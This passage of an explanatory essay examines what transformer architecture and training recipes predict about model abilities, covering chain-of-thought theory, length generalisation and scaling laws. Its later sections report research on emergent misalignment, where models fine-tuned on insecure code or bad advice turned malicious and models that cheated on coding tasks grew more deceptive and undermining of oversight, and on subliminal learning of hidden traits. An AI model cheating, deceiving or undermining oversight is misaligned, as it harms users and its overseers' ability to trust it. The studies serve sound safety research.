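If the cell contains 0, the transformer records in its chain of thought that the condition in instruction 1 failed, that it wrote a 1, and that it stopped. It has no actual tapes, so it works out what they would contain from this record.

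The method is also fairly efficient. A program that takes t steps on a Turing machine needs a chain of thought whose length is at most proportional to t·log t. For a million steps, this is about 20 million tokens times some constant. The method needs the chain of thought because a transformer that has to answer at once can't run every program.

The proof depends on several assumptions that real models don't meet. Qiu and colleagues set the weights by hand and don't show that training would find them. Their attention mechanism uses only the best match, whereas ordinary attention spreads its weight over many tokens. The arithmetic has to become more precise as inputs and running times grow, and the chain of thought has to be as long as the program requires. Their prompts are written in a special code of 23 tokens, not in English. The theorem shows that fixed weights don't by themselves limit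 a transformer to a fixed set of tasks, but it doesn't show that any existing language model can run every program.

In this transformer, the weights act as the processor and the prompt as the software. Someone who understood the architecture and weights perfectly could follow any program step by step, but couldn't say what the transformer would compute without seeing the prompt. Even with the prompt, they might not be able to say, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop, and this applies to any machine that can run every program.

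### Whether this is thinking that rebuilds itself

Kaarel argues that a system can't get far in mathematics without acquiring new ways of thinking that its fixed structure doesn't reveal. The regression networks support part of this. They were trained only to predict the right answers, but they acquired a method of learning that isn't in their code. Describing their weights as a store of facts would leave out most of what the networks do.

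But these networks don't change how they think while they are in use. A layer that performs gradient descent can learn endlessly many rules, all by the same procedure and with the same step size. This fits Byrnes's claim that a fixed, readable algorithm can discover an unlimited number of things. The procedure is also easy to understand, now that researchers have found it. So learned content can be a program without being the kind that Kaarel expects we won't understand.

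The transformer that Qiu and colleagues constructed comes closer to what Kaarel has in mind. A program in its prompt could write a better program into the chain of thought, run it, and later replace that one too. The system could then come to work in a completely different way without any change to its weights, so fixed weights don't refute Kaarel. But someone would still have to write the first program, or training would have to produce a model that writes it. We can't learn from in-context regression whether training does this, because a model can handle every regression prompt with a single learning method.

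## What an architecture tells us before any training

No choice of weights makes a single neuron compute XOR. This limit follows from the neuron's formula, so it holds for every neuron of that kind, trained or not. Theorists have looked for similar facts about transformers. Such facts are the best evidence for the architecture-only view because we can establish them without training a model or inspecting its weights.

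### Why one forward pass is shallow

A transformer layer processes all the tokens in its input in parallel, because no token's result depends on another token's result from the same layer. This is why transformers train so quickly on many processors at once. But some calculations need steps that each depend on the previous one, and the number of layers limits how many such steps fit into one forward pass. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers whether its input is ten words long or a hundred thousand.

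Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit precise with *threshold circuits*. A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are 1, as the AND and OR neurons did. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute everything a transformer's forward pass does. They let the number of gates grow as a power of n, the number of tokens, and assumed that the transformer stores each number in roughly log n bits. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

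*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual proof, which replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit and joins these circuits together. Attention is the hard part because it averages over up to n tokens, but threshold gates can compute an average in a fixed number of steps. Since the number of layers is also fixed, the whole circuit has a fixed depth.

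To see what this might exclude, suppose the input is a list of n shuffles of five cards, and the task is to say where the cards end up. Carrying out the shuffles one by one takes n steps. Combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs is quicker, since it turns 1,000 shuffles into 500, then 250, and after ten rounds into one. A million shuffles take twenty rounds. The number of rounds therefore grows slowly with n, while the depth of the transformer stays fixed. Adding up n hours on a clock is easier because their order makes no difference, and a circuit of fixed depth can do it by counting.

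A better circuit design might still handle the shuffles at a fixed depth. The shuffling problem is as hard as any in the class NC¹, so a fixed depth is insufficient only if NC¹ contains a problem that TC⁰ doesn't. Most theorists believe it does, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal's other examples, such as solving systems of linear equations, depend on similar conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

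In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved one limit without relying on any unproven conjecture. If a transformer rounds every intermediate result to a fixed number of bits, as real models do, then on long enough inputs it can't tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

All these results concern perfect answers on inputs of unlimited length, and real inputs may be too short for them to matter. If a model needed three layers for each round of combining shuffles, 36 layers would allow twelve rounds, enough to combine 4,096 shuffles. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that practical transformers may solve difficult problems when inputs are fairly short.

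### How a chain of thought adds depth

The limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output. Such a model can work out the order of the cards after one shuffle, write it down, and start the next forward pass from there. A thousand shuffles then take a thousand passes, but each pass handles only one.

Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. With a chain of thought of T tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can compute whatever a circuit of T gates can, however deep the circuit. Each token records the output of one gate. In their example, the first gate computes NOT x1, and the second computes the AND of that result and x2. If x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, the transformer writes 1 for the first gate. It then uses attention to fetch this 1 and x2, and writes 1 for the second gate.

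Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much a chain of thought helps depends on its length.

| Length of the chain of thought for n input tokens | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Every task for a machine with a fixed number of states, including the shuffles |
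| Up to any power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The results in the last two rows assume a simplified form of attention and a slightly more flexible way of rescaling numbers than usual. Li and colleagues' proof allows different weights for each input length. Neither paper proves that training would find suitable weights.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on such tasks. Without a chain of thought, the networks were mostly right about 20% of the time on the shuffles, no better than guessing a number from one to five. With a chain of thought, they solved the task. To test whether the chain of thought helped only by giving the networks more to learn from, the researchers also trained networks to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. These networks still failed on the shuffles but did reasonably well on clock sums of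 moderate length, as we would expect from the theory.

The theory also fits an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, in which a model wrote a row of dots instead of its working and did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots gave the model as many forward passes as written working would have, but no intermediate results to build on.

The clearest limit we can derive from the architecture largely disappears for a reasoning model. The model is still limited in the number of steps it can run, as every computer is. Because the architecture can run any polynomial-time algorithm given enough tokens, we can infer very little from it about which algorithms a particular model has learned.

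### A forecast from counting programs

The architecture is more informative about *length generalisation*, which is whether a model trained on short inputs can handle longer ones. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, predict this with C-RASP, a small programming language designed to match what transformers can do at any length. At each position in the input, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no answers. If a C-RASP program can solve a task, the theory predicts that a transformer will generalise to longer inputs.

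Checking whether brackets match is one such task:

1. At each position, count the opening and closing brackets so far.
2. Mark the position if there are more closing brackets than opening ones.
3. Accept the string if it has no marks and the two counts are equal at the end.

The string "())(" has two opening and two closing brackets, but the program marks the third position and rejects the string. The same three lines work for strings of ten brackets or ten thousand.

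Copying is harder. A transformer can copy a string in which no symbol occurs twice by finding the symbol it has just written in the original and writing the one that follows. This fails for 3132, where one 3 is followed by 1 and the other by 2. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings. In the idealised transformers that correspond to these programs, all the information about the first half of an input that the model uses to process the second half fits into a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, but copying 1,000 random binary digits takes all 1,000 bits. Whatever the constant of proportionality is, a long enough string requires more bits than this limit allows.

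Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 *regular languages*, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. The training inputs had up to 50 symbols, and the test inputs had up to 150.

| Task | Does a C-RASP program exist? | Did transformers generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | Yes | Yes |
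| Copy a string with repeated symbols | No | No |
| Recognise strings of a's of even length | Only with information about position | Only with information about position |
| Check that the last symbol other than e is b | No | No |

Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 of the 17 languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four. All 17 languages are in TC⁰, so the limit on depth can't explain why the transformers succeeded on some and failed on others. The researchers chose their training settings partly by how well the networks handled inputs of up to 100 symbols, which makes the successes slightly weaker evidence but the failures stronger evidence, because they occurred despite that selection.

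*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) makes the earlier forecasts more precise by giving a method that decides for any regular language whether it has a C-RASP program. The paper compares strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa with strings built from ab and aabb. The two languages look almost the same, but transformers generalise very differently on them.

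We can see why by treating each a as a step up and each b as a step down. In the first language, every trip below the starting level reaches the second level down exactly once. So whenever the walk is back at the start, it has stepped down to the first level below as often as to the second, which a counting program can check. In the second language, a trip above the starting level may or may not reach the second level up, so a forbidden string can have the same totals as a permitted one. For example, the forbidden string abaababb and the permitted string aabbaabb both step up to the first level twice and to the second level twice.

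Similar reasoning applies to more everyday tasks. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) considers whether a bag contains a certain colour after a series of additions and removals. If additions and removals always alternate, comparing their totals gives the answer. Counting can also solve a task with fewer layers than another method would use. One way to build a transformer that recognises a string of exactly 1,000 a's uses 1,000 layers. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) predicts from a variant of C-RASP that one layer is enough, and finds that it is.

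This is the best case for learning something from the architecture in advance, but the forecast also depends on an assumption about training. With enough numerical precision, a transformer can have weights that tell whether an input of any length contains an odd or even number of 1s, yet trained transformers still fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on. To explain such failures, Huang and colleagues assume a learner that finds the simplest transformer that fits all short inputs, such as one with few layers, small weights and little attention between distant positions. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the guarantees for a successor to C-RASP also assume an idealised learner. Gradient descent isn't such a learner, but it seems to behave enough like one for the forecasts to work. The forecasts are therefore closer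 to the training-recipe view than to the architecture-only view.

They also don't show when generalisation will happen. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can compute in general how long the training examples have to be. Someone who knows that a C-RASP program exists can expect a transformer to generalise eventually, but may not be able to say whether training examples of 50 symbols are long enough.

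### Whether errors must pile up

Some arguments move from the way language models work to the conclusion that they can't do something, without a theorem to connect the two. Since 2023, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail on long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct at the end is then

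(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.00004, or 1 in 23,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can correct an earlier one. The architecture doesn't guarantee either assumption. It also doesn't determine e, which depends on the weights and the task. If e were 0.00001, the formula would give a 1,000-token answer a 99% chance of being correct.

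Correction makes an even bigger difference. Suppose e is still 0.01, but a model that has gone off course gets back on course with probability 0.1 at each token. In the long run it is on course

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01)

of the time, or about 91%, however long the text gets. A reasoning model has opportunities to correct itself, since it can check its working in the chain of thought, and it has even more if it can run code and read the error messages. People who worked without ever checking anything would face LeCun's formula too.

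METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and cautions that METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If a 16-hour task took 100,000 tokens and no error could be corrected, a success rate of 50% would require e to be about 0.000007. So the model makes extremely few serious errors, or corrects many of them, or both.

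This refutes the claim that token-by-token models must fail at a few thousand tokens, but it doesn't show that errors no longer matter, because the model still fails half the time at that length. Many of METR's tasks also involve software, which a model can often test as it goes. LeCun's formula may still be a fair approximation where a model can't check its work and a single mistake spoils the result.

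### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles with this property in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. The models had to write out every move. They did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers gave them the procedure. Near that point they also began to write shorter chains of thought. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

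Critics replied that the solutions to the largest puzzles were impossible to write out within the models' output limits. At ten tokens per move, twenty disks would take more than ten million tokens. But eight disks would take only about 2,550, so output limits don't explain failures there. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten also disagreed about this. One first blamed the limits, but after looking through the paper concluded that the models usually just made a mistake, often within the first 100 moves.

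Occasional mistakes would be enough to make accuracy collapse. A model that gets one move in 370 wrong, and never corrects it, solves an eight-disk puzzle half the time but a ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, only 6% of the time. Accuracy falls steeply because the puzzles get longer so quickly, even though the model is just as good at each move. Such mistakes don't account for the models writing less on harder puzzles, so they are probably only part of the explanation.

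Another objection concerned a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Alex Lawsen pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the tests included cases no model could solve, with six or more pairs and a boat for three. If there are agents on both banks, each bank must have equal numbers of actors and agents. The boat can bring the agents on the near bank down to three, with three actors beside them. But someone has to row back, and an actor returning alone would make the numbers unequal, so at least one agent has to return every time.

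Later experiments supported both sides to some extent. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025), models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages. Meyerson and colleagues then solved the puzzle with twenty disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They gave a language model the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers.

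Voting helps because independent errors rarely coincide. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong, a majority of three independent attempts is wrong at most about 0.03% of the time. Over 1,000 moves, voting raises the chance of getting every move right from 0.004% to about 74%. But this system's success doesn't show that the model could plan the solution, since the researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the work.

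The collapse and the later success are both weak evidence about the architecture, because the models that failed were transformers and the one that succeeded very likely was too. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem even implies that a transformer with suitable weights could carry out the procedure in a long enough chain of thought. The Apple experiments are better evidence of what certain models had learned by 2025 and how they behaved when they had to work without outside help.

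### What "only predicts the next token" leaves out

The claim that a language model only predicts the next token is true of its output and of its objective in the first phase of training. People often take it to mean that the model can't really reason. Scott Alexander objects in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten) that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either.

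His best example is a task that really is next-token prediction: deciding when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. Researchers at Anthropic studied how their model Claude does this. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line. They found that it represents this count as a position along a helix in six dimensions, and compares it with other numbers by rotating the helix. "It predicts the next token" correctly describes this task, but no one could have worked out the helix from that description.

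Alexander also says that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. That theory is influential in neuroscience but not settled. His argument requires only that a simple objective can produce complicated machinery, as the addition networks also showed.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a related point about how much prediction can require. Suppose a transcript records a student's question to a physics professor, followed by the professor's answer. To predict that answer reliably, a model would need to know some physics. This shows that the prediction objective can reward knowledge, but not that a particular model has it, since a model that had seen the transcript in training might have memorised the answer.

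In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term *redescription fallacy* for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks some ability only because what it does can also be described in simpler, less flattering terms. Calling a language model "only matrix multiplication" can lead to this mistake.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, accepts one such description as literally true. Many networks are curve fitters, because replacing negative numbers with zero makes their output a patchwork of flat pieces. The absolute values in the pizza networks are a simple example, with two straight pieces that meet at zero. Those networks were both fitting a curve and adding numbers on a dial.

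Freeborn argues that a network understands something only if it contains an internal model that captures real patterns, so fitting a curve to data isn't enough. Real patterns are regularities that support good predictions and allow a much shorter description than a list of the data. He cites a 2017 experiment in which networks of the same design could memorise random labels perfectly but also generalised well when the labels were real. So we can't tell from the design alone whether a network has memorised its data or found a pattern in it. Freeborn suspects that networks' understanding is usually "fractured", with many pieces of knowledge that work locally and few general principles to connect them.

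Pointing out that an argument against a model only redescribes it at a low level can defeat a bad argument, but it is not evidence that the model can reason. Some low-level descriptions do show what a system cannot do. For example, a single neuron only compares a weighted sum with a threshold, and there is a proof that this prevents it from computing XOR. There is no such proof that a system that predicts the next token cannot reason. The theorems about chain of thought suggest the opposite, since a transformer gets past the limits of a single forward pass by writing one token at a time and reading it back.

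## How far the training recipe determines what is learned

The forecasts about length generalisation relied partly on an assumption about what models learn in training. The training-recipe view goes further and holds that knowing the recipe is enough to know what a model learns. One way to test this is to ask what someone could have predicted about a model from its recipe alone, without rerunning the training and before anyone had looked inside the model.

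### Predicting the loss

The most successful predictions concern the loss. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many smaller training runs, for the loss that a larger run will reach. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in 2022:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimates a model's loss as E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. At that loss, the model gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 7, as a geometric average. Twice as much data would lower the loss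 to about 1.91. The constants depend on the architecture and the data, so developers have to fit them again when they change the recipe.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model to industrial chemistry. Engineers choose the data, architecture and training process to get a model with roughly the loss they want, much as chemists choose reactants and conditions to get a product. But chemists also know the properties of their product, whereas nobody knows in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do.

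One reason is that the loss is an average over all the text, and a particular ability may depend on very few tokens. Suppose a calculation requires a model to get 50 tokens in a row right. If it gets each one right with probability 0.9, it completes the calculation about 0.5% of the time. With probability 0.99, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The loss on these tokens falls by about 0.1, but if only one token in 10,000 belongs to such a calculation, the average loss falls by about 0.00001. That drop would be too small to notice on a scaling curve, even though the model has gone from almost always failing the calculation to completing it more often than not.

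Developers can fit a separate curve to the ability itself, but only if they think of the ability beforehand and have a test for it. If small models always fail that test, their scores show no trend to fit.

We can infer even less about a network's methods from its loss, since the clock and pizza networks add equally well in different ways. In *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, Kaarel suggests that losses can be regular even when what networks learn isn't, because a network could learn a great many separate structures, each with some probability, and the loss roughly adds up their effects. Suppose there are 10,000 equally useful structures, and each has a 50% chance of being learned, independently of the others. About 95% of training runs will then learn between 4,900 and 5,100 of them, so their losses will be very similar. But any two runs will differ on about 5,000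 structures. Real structures are surely unequal and depend on one another, but the example shows that a scaling law can be accurate even if we have very little idea what a given model has learned.

### From patterns in the data to structure in the model

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a theory that would close this gap. They argue that patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside a network, and that these structures determine how the network handles unfamiliar inputs. Several solutions often fit the same data, so two networks can do equally well in training but behave differently on other inputs. They conclude that behavioural tests aren't enough to show that a widely used system is safe.

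Part of how training data shapes a model's internal structure is fairly well understood. Models tend to learn strong patterns first, as Saxe and colleagues' simplified networks did. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which small language models learned which words follow which before learning to match nested brackets.

Their main proposal comes from *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. The theory starts from the fact that many different weights can give a network nearly the same loss, and that the weights can vary much more around some solutions than around others while the loss stays nearly the same.

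A single weight w is enough to show what "room" means. Suppose its best value is 0. If the loss is w², the weight must stay between −0.01 and 0.01 to keep the loss below 0.0001. If the loss is w⁴, it can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. In general, the width of the range is proportional to

(permitted loss)^λ

with λ = 1/2 in the first case and λ = 1/4 in the second. This exponent is the *local learning coefficient*. Solutions with plenty of room have a low λ, and the theory treats them as simple.

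A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all of them according to how well they fit the data, so a region with a lot of room can win even if it fits slightly worse. After n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the learner prefers the solution with the lower value of

n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 30.

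| Training examples | Simple solution | Complex solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 579 | 707 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 5,192 | 5,276 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 51,115 | 50,345 | Complex |

The preference switches at about 19,800 examples. Because log n grows much more slowly than n, the more accurate solution is always preferred eventually, but a developer doesn't know whether training has gone on long enough for the switch to happen.

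Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this could be a problem for AI alignment, which they define as making sure a system tries to do what a human wants. The intended behaviour may involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a cruder rule gives the same result on most training examples. Training could then produce the cruder rule even if the intended behaviour fits the data better.

The theorems concern Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent, but some networks behave roughly as the theory would suggest. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe experiments on transformers that learned hidden rules from examples in the prompt. During training, the networks first approached a general method with a lower estimated λ, then moved to a memorising method with a higher one. The simpler method generalised better in this case, so simplicity isn't always dangerous.

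If the theory holds up, it will support the training-recipe view in principle, because it explains what a network learns in terms of its data. For now, we still need the trained weights. To use the formula, we have to know which solutions are competing and what their coefficients are, and researchers estimate a coefficient at weights that training has already found.

### Whether the path of training matters

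Kaarel doubts that the likelihood of training reaching a solution can be judged from the solution's immediate surroundings. He imagines the loss as a landscape with two craters, only one of which has a long valley running down into it. The bottoms of the craters can look exactly alike, but a ball rolling downhill from a random place is far more likely to end up in the crater with the valley.

The valley represents a solution that a network can build in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. OR has such a solution. If x1 is 1, the answer is certainly 1, so using x1 helps even before the network has learned to use x2. XOR is different, because knowing only x1 or only x2 leaves the answer equally likely to be 0 or 1. Similarly, if the task is to say whether the number of 1s among ten inputs is odd, any nine inputs are useless without the tenth. Kaarel cites research on *leap complexity*,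 which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network has to take into account at once. In a simplified setting, this number determines how hard a function is to learn.

Training can be far more likely to find a structure whose parts each help on their own than one that helps only when complete. Suppose a structure needs ten weights, each within a particular tenth of its range. If nothing improves until all ten are right, a random start has one chance in ten billion of meeting that condition. If each weight helps separately, gradient descent can get them right one after another. Kaarel therefore expects that nearly all the structures in trained networks are ones that training could reach in this way. He usually gives his claims in these notes a probability of about 95%, but cautions that talking about "structures" at all may soon be out of date.

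In a reply included in the notes, Pepin Lehalleur considers the objection broadly compatible with his approach. He says nobody claims that gradient descent matches Bayesian learning outside toy models, and he agrees that networks build their structures step by step. But he is more optimistic about finding measurable features of the landscape that control those steps. He expects λ to be the most important of them, though not the only one.

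He also takes Kaarel to mean that the path of training greatly affects the weights but barely affects the function they compute. The addition networks fit this reading, since they all learned to add even though their frequencies varied from run to run. But any networks that get every sum right will give the same answers. If a language model learns many structures by chance, as Kaarel suggests, two models with the same loss could well answer a particular question differently.

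Pepin Lehalleur compares the loss to the quantities physicists use to describe a gas, such as temperature. He thinks there must be other such quantities, because learning would be much more chaotic if the loss were the only one. Predicting a model's methods from its training recipe would require these missing quantities.

### Insecure code and bad advice

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on a dataset that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, paired with answers that contained security flaws.

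*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports that models in two control groups didn't become malicious. One group was fine-tuned on secure code and the other on insecure code presented as educational. The second group's code differed from the code in the main experiment only in its apparent purpose, so describing the recipe as "fine-tuning on insecure code" would have left out the difference that mattered.

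Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with other kinds of bad help. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers with the help of GPT-4o. They fine-tuned models on one set of answers at a time, asked each model 44 unrelated questions, and counted the answers that showed an intention to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ten quick ways to make money.

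All the sets of wrong advice had similar effects, which were stronger than that of insecure code. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than absurd ones. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when Wang and colleagues trained it with rewards instead of written answers. A reward is only a single number, so it can't have taught the model in detail how to be malicious. They think the training drew on something the model had already learned.

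To find out what this was, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

1. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's original training data and got 2.1 million features.
2. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on the test questions after fine-tuning.
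3. They strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it caused malicious answers, and weakened it in the fine-tuned models to see whether it prevented them.
4. Ten features were left that had strong effects.

One of the ten features, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", had the strongest influence on misalignment. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature directly. The reasoning models trained with rewards also sometimes described themselves in their chains of thought as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". The misbehaviour was easy to reverse. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 examples of good answers removed it completely.

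With this explanation, someone could have predicted from the recipe alone that training on bad medical advice would have the same effect as training on insecure code. But researchers found the explanation by examining the model, and it still isn't a reliable way to predict the effects of other recipes. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight, but not broadly malicious. Fine-tuning on human-written data produced broad misalignment only in models that also became slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned.

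In some cases, the researchers could tell from the toxic persona feature inside the model that a training procedure was causing misalignment before they could see the misalignment in the model's answers.

### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described an even stranger case in 2025, which they called *subliminal learning*. The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
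2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student on these numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same model, but without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat", though its training data contained only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, w1 and w2, which both start at 1. Its preference for cats is w1, and its output on a number task is w1 + w2. In the teacher, w1 has risen to 2, so the teacher outputs 3 on the number task, while the student, still at its starting weights, outputs 2. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, raises both of the student's weights to 1.1. This slightly increases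 the student's preference for cats, although it was trained only on the number task. In a large network, what a weight does depends on all the other weights, so this argument works only if the student and teacher started out the same.

The strength of the effect depends on training details that look harmless. Many developers fine-tune with *LoRA*, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction that is added to them. The simplest correction (rank 1) to a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights has only 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million, and a higher rank has more. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. Students trained by adjusting all their weights named cats 3% of the time, while students trained with a rank-1 correction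 did so 87% of the time.

Restricting how much the student model could change strengthened its preference, which many people would not expect because such restrictions usually limit side effects. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions, and that in this case the simple solutions express the preference more strongly. A student with more freedom could fit the numbers in another way. Penalising large changes to the weights also strengthened the preference, as did adding more number lists.

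Researchers have disagreed about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at middle LoRA ranks, weaker at lower and higher ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. When Feng and colleagues then chose the best step size separately for each rank, the rise at low ranks disappeared, and the effect declined from rank 1 to rank 256. They also found that training all the weights can pass on the preference but requires far more data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in a small model by training all its weights with plain gradient descent. So LoRA makes subliminal learning much easier but isn't necessary for it.

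Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that the effect is fragile, looks more secure. They trained students on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with a standard introduction that identified the student as Qwen, a model from Alibaba. When the same introduction preceded questions about animals, the best students mentioned wolves in 50% of their answers. Without it, they did so in 13%, not much more than the original model's 9%.

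Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They used small models with the same architecture, Pythia, and varied the starting weights and the order of the original training data. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs | Median rise in probability among successful runs |
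|---|---|---|
| Both starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point therefore isn't necessary, but it helps a lot in these models. But in OLMo, another family of models, students that shared only the training text with their teacher had a slightly larger median rise than students that shared only the starting weights.

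Part of the hidden signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared with the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

The rest has no settled explanation. One proposal is that a model can't raise the probability of a word such as "owl" without also raising the probability of certain numbers. Another is that the effect comes from rare places in the lists where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) created the preference by adding a fixed pattern to the teacher's internal activity, and found part of that pattern in the same layers of the student. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) trained students to match only a random selection of the values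 that make up the teacher's internal state. Students trained to match 500 or more values stayed close to the teacher's level of preference, and the effect largely disappeared only when they had one value to match.

These studies explain a good deal, but only after the fact. Someone who had read all of the student's training data would have seen nothing about cats. A defender of the training-recipe view could fairly reply that the full recipe includes where the numbers came from, and that anyone who knew about the teacher's instruction had reason to expect the effect. But the effect depends on how the teacher's weights turn a preference for cats into a tendency to produce certain numbers. So when one model writes another's training data, the recipe for the second model includes what the first has learned.

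### Whether structure can constrain content

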